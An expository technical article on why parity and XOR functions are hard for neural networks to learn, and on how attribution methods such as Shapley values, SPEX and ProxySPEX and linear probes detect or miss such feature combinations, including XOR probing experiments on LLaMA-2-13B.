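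They proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs, a special class of functions and a modified training procedure. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still calls the corresponding claim for parities a conjecture, with proofs under specific assumptions.

If the conjecture is right, learning the XOR of two bits takes about n steps, the same as learning a single feature, while the XOR of three bits takes about n². AND has a leap of 1 for any number of bits, because its expansion contains every lower-order term. Biased bits also add lower-order terms to a parity, but these are tiny for large parities.

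### Why long parities are hard for transformers

Transformers have further difficulty when more bits are relevant. The *average sensitivity* of a function is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. It is 1 for the AND of two bits, 2 for their XOR and n for the parity of n bits.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function of a long input must be brittle. Attention takes a weighted average over positions. If attention is spread over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To reverse its answer, the network has to amplify that small change, either with large weights or through layer normalization, the rescaling step at each layer. The same amplification makes the output change sharply when the weights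 change slightly.

They measure this brittleness as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random shift of all the weights. For outputs of +1 and −1, and apart from a small correction in wide networks, they show that

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n

in the limit of long inputs. The right-hand side is 1 for the parity of all n bits, and it approaches 0 if the number of relevant bits stays fixed. Solutions for long parities therefore occupy a tiny region of the possible weights, which training is unlikely to hit.

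Their experiments fit this account. On inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose with length for parity and was far lower for three less sensitive functions. In the successful runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. They also trained transformers on part of the inputs to random ten-bit functions. On the remaining inputs, the networks' outputs made the learned function less sensitive than the true one.

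Hahn and Rofin state the theorem's limits. It concerns very long inputs and describes the solutions, not the path training takes to them. It covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, which excludes most language models. It also doesn't imply that sparse parities are hard to learn, and transformers learn those well.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, give an upper limit on the error on new inputs. Its main term grows in proportion to the number of products in the target's expansion and to the cube of their size. In their experiments, the gap between training and test error also grew faster than linearly with size, up to products of five bits, the largest for which training succeeded. But an upper limit can't prove that large products are hard to learn, because the true error may be well below it. Their result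 also assumes an idealized learner that finds a solution at least as flat as one they built by hand, with weights at least as small.

Sensitivity also seems to matter outside yes-or-no functions of bits. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a 2025 finding by Vasudeva and colleagues that lower sensitivity is associated with flatter solutions and greater robustness in those settings too.

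Some failures on parity come from too little training. Paren trained a transformer for 10,000 steps on an 18-bit task. With 80,000 examples, it got only 50.6% of its training data right, and it did better with 8,000. When he increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer solved the task perfectly from 80,000 examples. The MLP learned tasks of up to 22 bits from 80,000 examples in the original 10,000 steps. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

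### Learning parity in written steps

A transformer can learn long parities much more easily if it writes down intermediate results. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it would write the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry is the XOR of the previous entry and the next input bit:

tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ XOR xᵢ.

Every step depends on two bits, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the input. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way and found that sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. The written steps also provide smaller targets to learn, which parity on its own does not. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers believe that learning the parity of random bits requires exponentially many examples, but networks can learn it efficiently when the training data include detailed intermediate computations.

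More recent papers have proved theorems about this advantage. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's analysis, the upper bound on the error grows linearly with input length if the network writes its steps, and exponentially if it answers in one pass. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that a simplified transformer rewarded for each correct step can learn all the steps of a sparse parity in a single update. However, someone has to supply or check those steps, and the steps of a sparse parity reveal which bits matter.

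A network can learn to do the intermediate steps without writing them out. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits a parity into a tree of two-bit parities. For four relevant bits among eight, two steps each combine a pair, and a third combines the results. During training, blanks gradually replace the written steps, so the network has to compute them in its hidden states. A network can therefore end up internally computing a parity that it would have struggled to learn from the final answers alone, and its output will show no trace of the steps.

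### What this implies about trained networks

These results make it likely that a trained network relies on low-order structure when the data contain any. Paren tested this with five weak features, each of which matched the answer 60% of the time, and one strong feature that always matched it. All six were parities, but the weak ones used only two to six bits. With 8,000 examples, both types of network struggled to use the strong feature once it spanned ten or more bits (fourteen or more when the weak features were simplest). *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in real models. In the two tasks it examined, strong interactions among several inputs mostly came with strong interactions among fewer of those inputs.

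Trained networks can still contain pure combinations. Two-bit XOR is easy to learn by all of these measures, and Paren's networks learned an eight-bit parity without help. The hardness results assume fair, independent bits and a target with no lower-order terms, whereas natural data often contain biases and intermediate results that make learning easier. They also concern only training and do not limit what someone could build into a network by choosing its weights directly.

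### Secret sharing

Cryptographers deliberately store information in a combination of parts so that no smaller set of those parts reveals it. To split a secret bit among k people, they give each person except the last a random bit, and give the last person the XOR of the secret and those bits. The XOR of all k shares is the secret, but any k − 1 shares look like independent coin flips, whatever the secret is.

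In 1979, Adi Shamir published a secret-sharing scheme that doesn't use XOR and can work without every share. Whoever sets it up chooses how many shares are needed to recover the secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. For example, suppose the secret is 7, the arithmetic is modulo 11, and two shares are needed. With a randomly chosen slope, say 3, three people receive the values of 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is the secret. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that person's point.

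In the sparse parity problem, the learner sees all the relevant bits but doesn't know which ones they are, so it can find them with enough computation. In secret sharing, someone who lacks a necessary share can't recover the secret with any amount of computation. If a network spread a bit over its units in the same way, a researcher whose recording missed one of the necessary units couldn't recover the bit either.

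## Attributing an answer to input features and to their interactions

A researcher with a trained network can choose its inputs, unlike a learner who sees only random examples. Suppose a network computes the parity of three bits out of 1,000. Flipping one bit changes the output only if that bit is one of the three, so 1,001 runs identify them without a search through 166 million triples. But flipping bits one at a time doesn't show how they combine, because a network that adds up the same three bits would produce the same list.

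Input attribution scores each feature of a single input, often by hiding some features and seeing how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the set S of features that stay visible a *coalition*. The *value function* v(S) is meant to be the prediction when only those features are known. Since the network needs a value for every feature, the researcher has to replace the hidden ones. The researcher can average the output over typical values or use a fixed *baseline*, which *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) says is often zero or the data mean. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice for Shapley values.

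Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the Shapley value of feature i, which averages what it adds to sets of other features, as

φᵢ = Σ p_t [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], with p_t = 1 / (n × C(n−1, t)),

where the sum runs over all sets T of other features, t is the size of T, and C(n−1, t) is the number of sets of that size. Every size therefore has the same total weight. For two features, the formula is

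φ_a = ½ [v(a) − v(none)] + ½ [v(ab) − v(b)].

### Shapley values for XOR

Take a network that computes a XOR b perfectly, and explain its output of 0 at the input (1, 1). First, replace each hidden bit with a fair coin and average the outputs. With both bits hidden, the average is 0.5. With only a visible, the output is 1 if the coin for b lands on 0 and 0 if it lands on 1, so the average is still 0.5. The same is true with only b visible. With both visible, the output is 0. Then

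φ_a = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.25,

and φ_b is also −0.25. Together they account for the drop from 0.5 to 0.

Now set hidden bits to 0 instead. With both hidden, the output is 0 XOR 0 = 0. With either bit visible, it is 1, and with both visible it is 0 again, so

φ_a = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0 − 1) = 0.

Adding a raises the output when b is hidden and lowers it when b is visible, and the two effects cancel.

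| Input | Hidden bits | v(none) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) | φ_a | φ_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With averaging, the scores at (0, 0) match those at (1, 1), and the scores at (0, 1) match those at (1, 0). Each bit's scores average to zero over the four inputs, but their mean absolute value is 0.25. A researcher who summarises a dataset by the mean score would conclude that neither bit matters, while the mean absolute score shows that both do. Nonzero scores for these bits violate the statistical association property, since neither bit alone is associated with the answer, but the scores correctly identify what the network uses.

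The scores for a single input don't show that the bits matter only together. At (1, 0), the additive model (1 + a − b)/2 also outputs 1, with a Shapley value of +0.25 for each bit. The difference appears only across inputs, since a = 1 always scores +0.25 in the additive model, but in XOR it scores +0.25 when b = 0 and −0.25 when b = 1.

Scores shrink as the parity includes more bits. With averaging, the output for a parity of k bits stays at 0.5 until all k are visible, so each bit's score is plus or minus 1/(2k), or 0.05 in size for ten bits. The *Banzhaf value*, which gives equal weight to every set T rather than to every set size, is plus or minus 1/2ᵏ, or about 0.001 in size for ten bits.

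Shapley values can also describe a dataset without any model, if v(S) measures the dependence between the target and the features in S taken together. With mutual information as the measure, v is 0 for either input of an XOR and 1 bit for the pair, so each input's Shapley value is half a bit. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) uses other measures of dependence, and the two inputs again receive equal scores, 0.265 each for a measure based on distance correlation. The importance scores built into XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, assigned all the importance to one input. A likely reason is that a tree's first split on XOR data barely reduces the error and its second split removes all of it, so the input used in the second split receives all the importance.

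### Planted XOR logic in DNA sequences

In *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019) tested attribution on a network that had learned an XOR from data. They generated 100,000 DNA sequences containing patterns chosen from CAGGTC, GCTCAT and CGCTTG. The label was 1 only if a sequence contained CAGGTC and exactly one of the other two. They added 20,000 random sequences labelled 0. A convolutional network, which scans the sequence for short patterns, learned to score a random positive above a random negative 98.5% of the time on held-out sequences.

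Liu and colleagues then applied three methods that score every base of a sequence. A *saliency map* uses the gradient of the output with respect to each base, and a variant multiplies this gradient by the input. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference sequence. On a positive sequence, the methods could highlight only the two patterns present, not the third. On a negative sequence with all three patterns, each method gave all three the same sign, although a positive label requires CAGGTC and is ruled out when the other two occur together. The saliency methods gave CAGGTC a negative score. The researchers conclude that these visualizations can't distinguish XOR from AND.

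The evidence comes from one network and one example sequence of each class, and part of the failure is due to the three methods. For a perfect network that outputs 1 or 0, with hidden patterns treated as absent, the exact Shapley values on the negative sequence are +1/3 for CAGGTC and −1/6 for each of the others. These signs separate the required pattern from the other two but don't reveal the XOR, because a network that treated each of the other patterns as evidence against a positive label could produce the same scores.

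*Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks* ran an earlier genomic test on sequences of only two bases. The label was 1 if exactly one of two conditions held: the first base was A or T, or the second was G. Thirty networks classified all 16 sequences perfectly. According to the paper, methods such as DeepLIFT have to summarise an interaction between positions with one score per base. The second condition of this XOR holds for only a quarter of the sequences, so the first base alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The second base is independent of the label, just as *not* is when one city statement in ten is negated.

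Liu and colleagues' own method, DeepResolve, searches for activations in a middle layer that maximise the score of a class, rather than starting from an input sequence. It repeats the search from random starting points. Units that detect CAGGTC were positive in every run. Units for the other two patterns had opposite signs, and which was positive varied between runs. DeepResolve flags units with such inconsistent signs as non-additive, and it correctly identified the XOR pair.

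When Liu and colleagues applied the method to networks for 422 experiments on real transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA), only two networks showed possible non-additive units. They conclude that the binding logic of single factors is mostly additive. However, each positive sequence was centred on a known binding pattern, and the negatives were shuffled versions of the positives. The networks could therefore probably tell them apart by detecting that one pattern, without learning an interaction.

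### Scoring pairs of features

The four values of v needed for two Shapley values also give a score for the pair:

v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none).

The interaction score is the effect of revealing a when b is visible, minus its effect when b is hidden. It is zero if the two contributions add. For XOR at (1, 1), the score is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5 with averaging and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 with hidden bits set to 0. Both scores are negative because the output with both bits visible is lower than it would be if their separate effects added.

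With averaging, the interaction is +0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is equally strong at every input. With the zero baseline, it is −2 at (1, 1) and zero at the other three inputs, where at least one bit already equals its baseline and hiding that bit changes nothing. Someone who explained only the input (1, 0) with this baseline would give all the credit to a and find no interaction.

Gradient-based methods have a similar problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients and acknowledges that the method doesn't address interactions. The formula a + b − 2ab extends XOR to values between 0 and 1, and its gradient with respect to a is 1 − 2b. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), b rises from 0 to 1, so this gradient falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero. Both bits therefore score zero, as they do at (0, 0). *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows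 that, for a trained XOR network, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives identical scores when both features are on and when both are off. The paper's own method, Integrated Hessians, uses second derivatives and detects the negative interaction when both are on. For a + b − 2ab, the second derivative with respect to a and b is −2, the same as the pair score with a zero baseline.

With more than two features, the interaction of a pair can depend on which others are visible. For any set S, Thies and colleagues define the interaction in the presence of T as

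Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(s − ℓ) v(T ∪ L),

where L runs over all subsets of S, and s and ℓ are the sizes of S and L. The main indices differ in how they combine these values. The Möbius coefficient uses only the case where T is empty. The Shapley interaction index averages over all T with equal weight for each size, and the Banzhaf interaction index gives each T equal weight. Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf stop at a chosen order. The two Faith indices come from fitting the best model of that order to v.

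These choices matter for parity. For example, if the input is (1, 1, 1) and hidden bits are set to 0, the three-bit parity v is 1 when an odd number of bits are visible.

| Index | Each bit | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 0 | 4 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | −2/3 | not scored |
| Faith-Shapley, up to pairs | 1/3 | 0 | not scored |
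| Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | not scored |

The pair interaction is −2 when the third bit is hidden and +2 when it is visible, so indices that weight the two cases equally are zero. A researcher who used Faith-Banzhaf and stopped at pairs would get zero for every bit and every pair, even though the model depends on all three bits. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair −2 + 4/3 = −2/3, the pair's Möbius coefficient plus a third of the three-way interaction.

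### SPEX

Scoring every group of features becomes impossible for long inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that benchmarks for interaction indices had used at most about 20 features. Their method handles around 1,000 by assuming that a few interactions, each involving only a few features, account for most of the change in the model's output when features are hidden.

SPEX first replaces some words of the input with a mask token and records a single number from the model, such as its score for "positive review". For longer answers, it records how probable the model finds its original answer. SPEX then describes these numbers as a sum of parities:

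v(S) = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of features in K that are visible),

with one coefficient F(K) for every possible group K. This resembles the earlier expansion by order, but the variables describe which features are visible, not what values they have. With 1,000 words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, and SPEX has to find the few large ones without looking at the rest.

It does this with a set of 256 related masks, which sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and reveals only the sum in each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient, but the sum doesn't show which group of features it belongs to. To find out, SPEX repeats the measurements with certain features reversed, so that visible ones become hidden and hidden ones visible. Suppose the large coefficient belongs to words 3 and 7. Reversing only word 3 changes its sign, but reversing both words, or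 only word 5, doesn't. Each repetition therefore shows whether the unknown group contains an odd number of the reversed words.

Reversing 1,000 words one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead reverses sets of words taken from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. With the settings in the paper, this takes only 55 repetitions, and the code can tolerate some wrong signs caused by smaller coefficients. SPEX sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways. When it identifies a coefficient in one sorting, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two, which can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that previously held two.

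The total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls for inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, and 31,488 for inputs of 93 to 215 features. For inputs of 8 to 11 features, the same formula gives 16,128 calls, but there are at most 2,048 different masks, so trying every mask takes fewer calls.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets: HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting. They used sentences as features for HotpotQA and words for the film reviews and DROP. They measured *faithfulness*, the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts when random features are hidden.

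| Dataset and input size | SPEX | LIME | Pairwise Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

LIME scores features one at a time, so these gaps suggest that interactions matter in all three tasks. An exhaustive search over groups of features, where feasible, sometimes does slightly better than SPEX. For HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. Shapley values often scored below zero, but they are designed to add up to the output for the full input, not to predict the output for masked inputs.

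Faithfulness in this sense mostly measures how well SPEX describes the model's response to heavily damaged text, since a random mask hides about half the words. A score of 0.71 for long reviews therefore doesn't establish how well it describes the response to the intact review. Other tests came closer to ordinary use. On HotpotQA, SPEX recovered the sentences that people had marked as necessary for each answer better than third-order Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf did. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three marked sentences.

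Kang and colleagues also examined a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For a small Llama model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which supports those negative scores.

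### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, the later method of Butler and colleagues, reduces the number of model calls by assuming that a large coefficient for a group of features comes with large coefficients for some smaller groups within it. The method has four steps:

1. Hide random sets of features and record the model's output for each.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones, to predict the output from the mask.
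3. Calculate the coefficients F(K) of the trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough on film reviews and captioned images.
4. If it improves the fit, re-estimate those coefficients from the recorded outputs.

For an input with n features, Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n model calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. They tested reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. On average, their explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model that scored features separately. On reviews and images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, but it was only about three times faster for reviews and five times faster for images.

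The same procedure works for anything one can switch off. Butler and colleagues applied it to 96 attention heads (the separate units of attention within a layer) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using the model's accuracy on history questions as v. Removing heads chosen with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than removing heads chosen by scoring each head separately. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the response in late layers than in early ones.

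To justify their assumption, Butler and colleagues listed the largest coefficients for 20 reviews and 20 captioned images. For each group of features on a list, they calculated the share of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also listed. The average was always above 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because single features pass automatically if the constant term is on the list. A list with the constant, 79 single features and 20 pairs made from other features would score exactly 80%, even though none of its pairs fits the assumption. More convincingly, nearly 100% of the listed groups could be built up one feature at a time with every intermediate group also on the list.

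### Pure parity as a test

In a pure parity, no smaller group of features has a large coefficient. Butler and colleagues tested this case with a sum of ten parities, each over five randomly chosen features. The boosted trees did poorly, although they had clearly beaten the other models tested when all the smaller groups were also present.

This happens because a tree splits the data on whichever feature reduces the error most. For a parity of five features, splitting on any one of them leaves the same average output in both halves, so a relevant feature reduces the error no more than an irrelevant one. The last feature becomes useful only after a branch has split on the other four. Among thousands of trees, some will split by chance on one feature of a two-feature parity and then on the other because it now reduces the error, but four such chance splits in a row are much less likely.

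However, these parities describe the response to masks, and a network that computes XOR doesn't always respond to masks this way. The coefficients at (1, 1) depend on how the researcher hides the bits.

| Hidden bits | F(none) | F(a) | F(b) | F(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set to 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| averaged | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

If masked bits are set to 0, the response is a pure parity, which violates the assumption behind ProxySPEX. If masked bits are averaged over instead, the output changes only when both bits are visible, so the response is an AND of the masks. The single-bit coefficients are as large as the pair's, and the assumption holds. A real model whose coefficients fit the assumption may therefore still compute a pure XOR of its inputs.

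Averaging makes large parities hard to detect for a different reason. With five bits, the output changes only when all five are visible, which happens in one random mask out of 32. With ten bits, this happens in one mask out of 1,024. Each coefficient is correspondingly small, so random masks provide little evidence for any one of them.

Methods for explaining language models usually hide words by replacing them with a fixed token, and the resulting model outputs can be close to a pure parity. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates the sentence positive (1) if "never" and "fails" are both visible or both hidden, and negative (0) if only one is visible. Each word then has a Shapley value of ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = 0, while their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. A real model is unlikely to be this symmetrical, and any imbalance creates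 single-word coefficients that a tree could use.

A user of ProxySPEX can check how well the trees predict the output for new masks. A poor fit suggests that the trees are missing something, but even trees that fit well may have missed a parity that accounts for only a small part of the variation in the output.

Thies and colleagues designed ProxySHAP to correct such errors. It also fits trees, but then estimates the interactions left in the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and other leading estimators. In principle, the correction can recover a parity that the trees missed. But the correction's noise grows quickly with the size of the group, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of k among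 n features. For groups of five among 100 words, the second condition requires far more than 100 million calls.

SPEX doesn't need the smaller groups and uses about 31,000 calls for an input of that size, so it is more suitable when a researcher suspects a pure combination. It still requires that only a few coefficients be large, and the paper's settings are close to their limit for groups of five. Kang and colleagues guarantee that the basic decoder will identify a group only when the number of features in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

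## What linear probes show about combined features

Attribution methods change a network's inputs and record how its output responds. Probing looks at the activations in between. To train a linear probe for a feature z, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and records the activation vector r at one layer for each of them. The network itself stays fixed. The probe estimates the probability that z = 1 as

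p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·r + c))),

where w·r is a weighted sum of the activations and c is a constant. Training chooses the weights and the constant to minimise the average of −log p over inputs with z = 1 and −log(1 − p) over the rest. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs left out of training. This step matters because activation vectors often have more entries than there are training examples, and a linear classifier can then fit almost any labels perfectly.

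### Reading a probe's accuracy

A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the activations contain the information. If a layer stores two fair bits along separate directions, the activations determine their XOR, but no linear probe can predict it with more than 75% accuracy. A probe with two hidden units can predict the XOR perfectly, but the probe may be combining the bits itself, so its success doesn't show that the network has combined them. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) gives a general warning that more complex probes may be more accurate but may also find features the network doesn't use.

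*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some of the features they use as linear directions from the strong claim that they represent all of them this way. Several recent studies give counterexamples to the strong claim, so a network may represent a feature even when a linear probe fails to find it.

A linear probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method described below, removed linear information about parts of speech from one layer of the language model BERT at a time. This had little effect on the model's predictions up to layer 8 and the most effect at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. Writers still infer use from accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes read the truth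 of a statement best from the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is already determining the truth there. The probes show only that something closely tied to truth can be read from those layers.

### XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B

In January 2024, Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a language model makes XORs readable even when they serve no apparent purpose. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had suggested that models often do this. Marks found the idea implausible and ran the experiment to prove him wrong.

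Marks took the balanced city statements and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. Every sentence had three binary features: whether the name was Alice, whether the sentence contained *not*, and whether it was true. He chose the XOR of name and negation because it has no natural meaning. He recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14 at the final full stop, then trained probes on 80% of the 3,000 statements and tested them on the other 20%.

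In every case he checked, a linear probe could read the XOR of two features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. This held when the name came at the end of the sentence, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". But the XORs were less prominent than the features. Negation lay along the first principal component of the activations and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

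As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter of the model, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read name and negation, because each word still had its own fixed vector. The probe for their XOR scored no higher than 75%, the score of a probe that computes "a or b".

In the shuffled model, the probe for truth scored below 50%, which puzzled readers. The likely cause is the balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, and five of them are true. If eight go into the training set and five of those are true, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth will get both wrong. Marks reran the experiment with 10,000 new inputs to check that the main result didn't depend on this problem. Randomly splitting other balanced datasets built to study XOR is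 likely to create the same bias.

Other attempts gave weaker results. One commenter tested an unnamed internal model, using the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes for the separate features were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached 75% at most. A probe can reach 75% without an XOR direction, so this result, which the commenter reported with low confidence, is not evidence for one. Another commenter tested the much smaller Pythia-70M and found XOR probe accuracy above 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

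Marks also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative ones. After that, no linear probe can read negation, but probes could still read both the name and the XOR of name and negation. Combining the name with the XOR recovers the negation.

This problem affected contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised probing method. CCS compares two versions of each statement, one labelled "true" and one labelled "false", and looks for a direction that gives them opposite answers. It first subtracts the average for each label so that the direction can't just track the label. When researchers at Google DeepMind added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to each statement, CCS could find the XOR of the label and the random word. That XOR differs between the two versions of every statement, and subtracting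 the averages doesn't remove it.

### Why the XOR is readable

One of several explanations Marks and the commenters discussed is that the XORs are useful. If a, b and their XOR are all linearly readable, so is every other yes-or-no function of a and b, and early layers may compute many combinations before it is clear which ones will be needed. But the XOR of "true" and "banana" seems useless. Computing XORs of XORs as well would soon exceed the model's capacity, so the model would have to stop after combining many pairs of features.

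Alternatively, no task may require the XOR, and it may arise from the mixing of many other features. The shuffled model suggests that random mixing isn't enough. Marks gave the most weight to a version in which the trained model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b, so that a probe can add up the weak signals. In a commenter's simulation of random ten-layer networks, the XOR was readable only when the input repeated each feature many times. The commenter thought such redundancy was common in transformers.

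A third suggestion is that the network encodes feature *a* slightly differently when feature *b* is present. For example, an attention head that carries information about both features has less capacity for *a* when it also has to carry *b*. This explanation nearly restates the result, because the encoding of *a* must depend on *b* whenever a linear probe can read the XOR exactly, whatever the cause. The probe's accuracy therefore can't distinguish between the three explanations.

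Later work showed that it takes little to make an XOR readable. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time. Each of the network's 1,000 ReLU units gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs a and b, the units therefore fall into four classes according to their weights for a and b. The table gives the outputs of each class when no other input interferes and each unit adds a constant of 0.05.

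| a | b | A: weights 0.1, 0.1 | B₁: 0.1, −0.25 | B₂: −0.25, 0.1 | C: −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted sums of the four columns give

a AND b = 4A − 4B₁ − 4B₂ + 4C

a = 4A + (8/3)B₁ − 4B₂ − (8/3)C

a XOR b = (20/3)B₁ + (20/3)B₂ − (40/3)C.

(Newgas swaps B₁ and B₂ in the formula for a, which gives b.) The network never had to compute an XOR, but the XOR can be read from the same units. The weight vector that reads it is about 2.4 times as long as the one that reads a. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so when a and the XOR fit the training data equally well, training will tend to produce a probe that reads a. Newgas notes that one common type of penalty can reverse this tendency in some cases.

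When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights, the readout showed a similar pattern. With sparse inputs and enough units, even a random layer makes every yes-or-no function of a few features linearly readable, with some error. A readable XOR is therefore not good evidence that training rewarded the network for computing it. Newgas's network has one layer and clean, separate inputs, so the result doesn't settle which mechanism operates in LLaMA-2-13B, where shuffled weights were not enough to make XOR readable.

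### When a probe meets new data

Marks was surprised because readable XORs ought to stop probes from working on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on inputs where b is always false. On those inputs, a XOR b equals a, so the probe could learn either one. If b is true in the test data, the XOR is the opposite of a, and a probe that learned the XOR would give wrong answers.

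Write a, b and their XOR as α, β and x, each +1 or −1, and let the activations contain them along three perpendicular directions:

r = (α, β, κx).

The number κ is the strength of the XOR direction relative to the others. A simple probe takes its weights from the difference between the average activation with a true and the average with a false. In the training data x = α, so the two averages are (1, −1, κ) and (−1, −1, −κ). Half their difference is (1, 0, κ), and the probe's score is

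score = α + κ²x.

This is α(1 + κ²) when b is false and α(1 − κ²) when b is true. If κ = 1, the score for every test input is zero, so the probe performs at chance. If κ = 0.5, the margin falls from 1.25 to 0.75, but every answer is still correct when there is no noise.

The table adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction and assumes enough training data to find the averages accurately.

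| XOR strength κ | Margin, b false | Margin, b true | Accuracy, b false | Accuracy, b true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | almost 100% | 0.4% |

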